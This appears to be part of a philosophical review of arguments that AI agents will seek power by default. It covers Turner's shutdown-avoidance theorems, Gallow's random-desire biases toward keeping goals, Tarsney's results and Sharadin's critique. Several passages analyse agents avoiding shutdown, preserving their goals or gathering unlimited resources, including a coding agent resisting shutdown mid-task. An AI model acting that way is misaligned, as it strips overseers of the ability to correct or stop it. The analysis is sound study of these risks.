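The theorems describe what holds for most reward functions, counted by ways of rearranging the rewards among states. Rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways, and 18 of them favour the second door. Turner and colleagues say that one state offers more options than another if, after we relabel some of the states, the agent can do everything from the first that it could do from the second. They prove that the state with more options has more power under at least as many rearrangements as the other does. They also prove that moving to the larger set of options is optimal under at least as many rearrangements as moving to the smaller one, provided the agent can't reach either set in another way.

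This result doesn't require independent utilities, because it holds for the rearrangements of any prior we start with. Even if we start with a reward of 10 for A and 0 for everything else, the second door is better in three of the four places we could put the 10.

Researchers often represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, so Turner and colleagues infer that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. They also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

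However, the action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for more goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time. We get the same figures in a building where a corridor leads to rooms A and B, and a hall leads either to room C or, by a slightly longer route, to the corridor. An agent has more power in the hall because it can reach all three rooms from there. But an agent that slightly prefers to arrive sooner enters the hall only if C is the best room. The theorem doesn't cover this building, because the agent can reach A and B either way.

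### Whether rearrangements are probabilities

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of every other set of options, so most rearrangements favour entering it. If this predicts real behaviour, we can prevent agents from causing harm by telling them about Dreamland.

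The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this plausible, but points out that it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Valuing the states similarly corresponds to the case in the two-door example where B, C and D are strongly correlated.

He also argues that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. In one of the two ways of arranging these values, robbery has the higher value. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 arrangements. But listing more crimes doesn't make it more likely that his upbringing made him a criminal.

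This is a serious objection to treating the share of rearrangements as a probability. Doing so is easier to justify for states that an agent never reached in training, because swapping the rewards of those states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training. But two goals that fit the training equally well may not be equally likely to result from it.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom holds that survival, resources, better technology and a few other things are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He also thinks that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine.

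Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Her utilities for the outcomes are independent, have the same expected value, and are each equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. Given any two acts in a single decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either one. But Gallow finds three biases when there are more than two acts or the decision has several stages.

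One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance, if the outcomes' utilities are drawn independently from the same bell curve. Suppose Sia has three acts. The first has a certain outcome, the other two each have four equally likely outcomes, and no two acts share an outcome. Averaging four independent utilities halves their spread, so the expected utility of an uncertain act is rarely very high or very low. The certain act is therefore the best about 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%. The certain act is also the worst about 40% of the time, but Sia can then choose another act.

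Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can later choose between a and b, but if she changes them, her new desires will make her choose a. The three possible results are "keep and get a", "keep and get b" and "change and get a". If their utilities are independent draws from one distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best result is one where she keeps her desires.

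The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day for five days and can take only one. If she knows which prizes are coming, she takes the first one only if it is her favorite, so she waits 80% of the time.

Gallow doubts that these biases make catastrophe likely. A bias towards later choices need not favour survival. Suppose Sia can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and will face the same decision again if she survives. Her bias then favours roulette, because it can lead to more choices. Eliminating humanity might also leave more to chance, since people would respond unpredictably, and it might lead to fewer choices, since other agents often create them. Finally, a bias can raise an act's probability and still leave it low. People asked for a number up to a billion favour round numbers, for example, but hardly anyone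 will name 500,000,000.

### Single plans and classes of plans

A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that his models leave out actions such as improving technology, which most random goals would favour early on because they give the agent more control later. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. More plans may begin with improving technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

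The commenter then argued that Gallow's equal odds apply to single plans, while the instrumental convergence thesis is about classes of plans. In the two-door example, the agent has four plans, one for each outcome, and is equally likely to prefer either of any two. But three of the four begin with the second door, so the best plan usually begins there. Similarly, most of the best plans could begin with improving technology even though no single plan is favoured over another.

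The commenter also proposed a case that would remove both of Gallow's biases. In this case, the world is predictable, and improving technology gives each later action ten times the effect without changing the number of available actions.

Whether we can predict what an advanced agent will do depends on the prior over its goals. For example, an agent might have ten moves, and on each it can turn a dial one notch up, one notch down or not at all, so the dial can finish in 21 positions. If the agent spends its first move getting a tool that turns the dial ten notches at a time, the dial can finish in 19. If the agent's utilities for these positions are independent, the tool gives it no advantage. But if its utility rises steadily in one direction, it will always get the tool, because it can then turn the dial 90 notches that way instead of ten.

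Other commenters objected to Gallow's assumption of independence because similar outcomes usually have similar value. Their objection weakens the conclusion that resources and technology have no special appeal, but it also weakens forecasts that count similar outcomes separately. Both sides need a prior that reflects which differences an agent would care about.

### When goals can be left unknown

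Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks which predictions hold for almost any prior over goals. He requires the prior to treat all outcomes alike, give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and exclude agents that value every outcome equally, but he doesn't assume independence. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries.

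If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger option, assuming the agent breaks ties at random. The agent is certain to choose it if, starting from any lottery in the smaller option, the larger one also lets the agent shift a little probability between any two outcomes. Whatever its goals, the agent can then improve on the smaller option's best lottery by shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger option. If the smaller set of lotteries fits inside the larger one in this way only after we relabel the outcomes, the agent is still more likely to choose the larger option, but not certain to.

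Tarsney admits that real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most choices rule something out. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent exclude any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option lets the agent make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

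| Agent | Exclude one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The figures are expected utilities. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't predict which option an unknown agent will choose without knowing which kind is more common.

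The prediction that an agent will seek power is much firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would want such power unless it already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks his results may not be very informative in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

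Having power in this sense also doesn't have to disempower anyone else. He describes friends ordering a pizza who each have absolute power over it, because they are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad points out that Bostrom goes from claiming that something is useful for most goals to claiming that most agents will pursue it. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would help him but would take more time than he thinks the money is worth. An agent that pursues some power also might not pursue enough to disempower humanity.

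Tarsney's results partly answer this, since a utility function can include everything an agent cares about. An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, so we can't predict with certainty that it will seek power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion. But that reply works only if we know nothing about those goals. Once developers have trained an agent to respect people's wishes, we no longer have reason to treat the two as equally likely.

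In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, we have to say more likely than what, and he argues that the comparison must always be with a particular alternative. For almost any goal an agent called Brett might have, he will do better by cooking and eating people than by eating poison. This isn't a reason to fear Brett, because he will rarely have to choose between the two.

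The same applies to resources. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but few agents will face that choice. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but according to Sharadin, doing so doesn't promote most goals. For example, $1 is as good as $1 million if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now.

Sharadin's argument works well for goals that an agent can complete with few resources, but not for one of Bostrom's examples, an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, because more computers always let it calculate more digits. How often agents will have a reason to seek extreme resources therefore depends on how many have open-ended goals like this one. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown such goals to be common, and that drawing goals at random doesn't show it either.

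### Agents that are only partly coherent

Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney all assume that agents maximise expected reward or utility, though Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that optimisation guarantees this. If agents are only partly coherent, some of the predictions weaken gradually and others fail completely.

If the agent at the two doors has a ranking but takes the wrong door with probability e, it takes the second door with probability 3/4 − e/2. At an error rate of 11%, the rate that fitted the cichlids, this is 69.5%. But the calculation assumes that the agent will choose well once it is through the door. If it knows that it will pick among B, C and D at random, the second door is worth only the average of the three, and keeping its options open gives it no advantage. For utilities drawn from a symmetric distribution, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either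 door.

Errors also matter more in long plans. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes only 36% of its plans. So we may be able to predict what a partly coherent agent will try to do, but not whether it will succeed. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do much better.

Variation between runs affects some forecasts more than others. If an agent adopts a new random ranking at the start of each run and keeps it to the end, it still goes through the second door in three quarters of the runs. But seeing it choose B in one run doesn't help us predict which outcome it will choose in the next.

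Incomplete preferences have a similarly mixed effect. An agent that can't compare A with any of the other outcomes has no preference between the doors, so the 3/4 forecast fails. For the same reason, the forecast that agents will avoid shutdown fails for the kind of agent Thornley and colleagues wanted to train.

However, Tarsney's prediction of certainty doesn't need completeness. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear but can't compare either with a wedding album. If a larger option extends the range of lotteries available from a smaller one in every direction, then for any lottery the smaller option offers, the larger one offers a version with a slightly higher chance of an apple and a slightly lower chance of a pear. By independence, the agent prefers that version. So an agent that compares whole plans won't choose the smaller option, even though it has no preference between many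 of the outcomes.

If an agent is coherent only within a task, we can predict that it will seek what the task requires. A coding agent that needs access to a server will try to get it, and may try to stop anyone from shutting it down before it finishes. But we have no reason to expect it to save computing time for future tasks or protect its present goal after the task ends. The relevant prior then covers the tasks people assign and the ways an agent might misunderstand them, both of which developers can study directly.

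### Danger without coherence

An incoherent agent can do as much harm as a coherent one. A building robot that prefers a car park to a garden, a garden to a pond, and a pond to a car park will keep digging up the site for as long as it has fuel. If it can order more fuel, it will, so its demand for resources is unlimited. A coherent robot would stop after building its favourite of the three, whichever that was.

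An agent also only needs to be consistent for long enough to carry out a harmful act. If one run in 100,000 ends with the agent deleting a hospital's records, a million runs will produce about ten such incidents, whatever the agent does in the others. Incoherence offers more protection against harms that need months of planning or many copies of an agent working towards the same result. Even then, a person with a consistent plan could direct the agents and correct their mistakes.

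### Evidence from training

One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is the one that actual training produces. Gallow likewise concludes that predicting the dangers of superintelligence requires empirical work on what desires, if any, AI systems will have. The same applies to the prior over coherence, because training can make an agent more consistent while also changing what it pursues.

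Researchers would have to estimate both together. Suppose a developer trains 200 agents from different random starting points, and 125 of them take the second door. We would expect this if half of them were coherent with random goals and half chose at random, but also if all of them were coherent and training had made A the favourite of 75 agents instead of the 50 expected by chance. To tell which, the developer could ask every agent to choose between each pair of outcomes. Every agent's choices will fit a ranking if all the agents are coherent, but only about 69% of the agents will pass this test if half choose at random.

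The tests should also include situations unlike those in training. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it said it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Its answer is some evidence about the goals that training produces, but it is only a stated preference, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for outcomes they had ranked higher. A developer would therefore also need to see what the agent did when it had the means to act.

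A forecast also depends on which decisions an agent will face. Gallow assigns these decisions no probabilities because he knows of no natural way to, but developers can record the decisions their agents face in use. If none of 1,000 independently trained agents takes a dangerous option in a test, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of agents trained in the same way would take it in that situation. We can't infer from this what they would do with a real chance of nearly absolute power. Few tests can offer such a chance, so forecasts for that case will still depend partly on the two priors.
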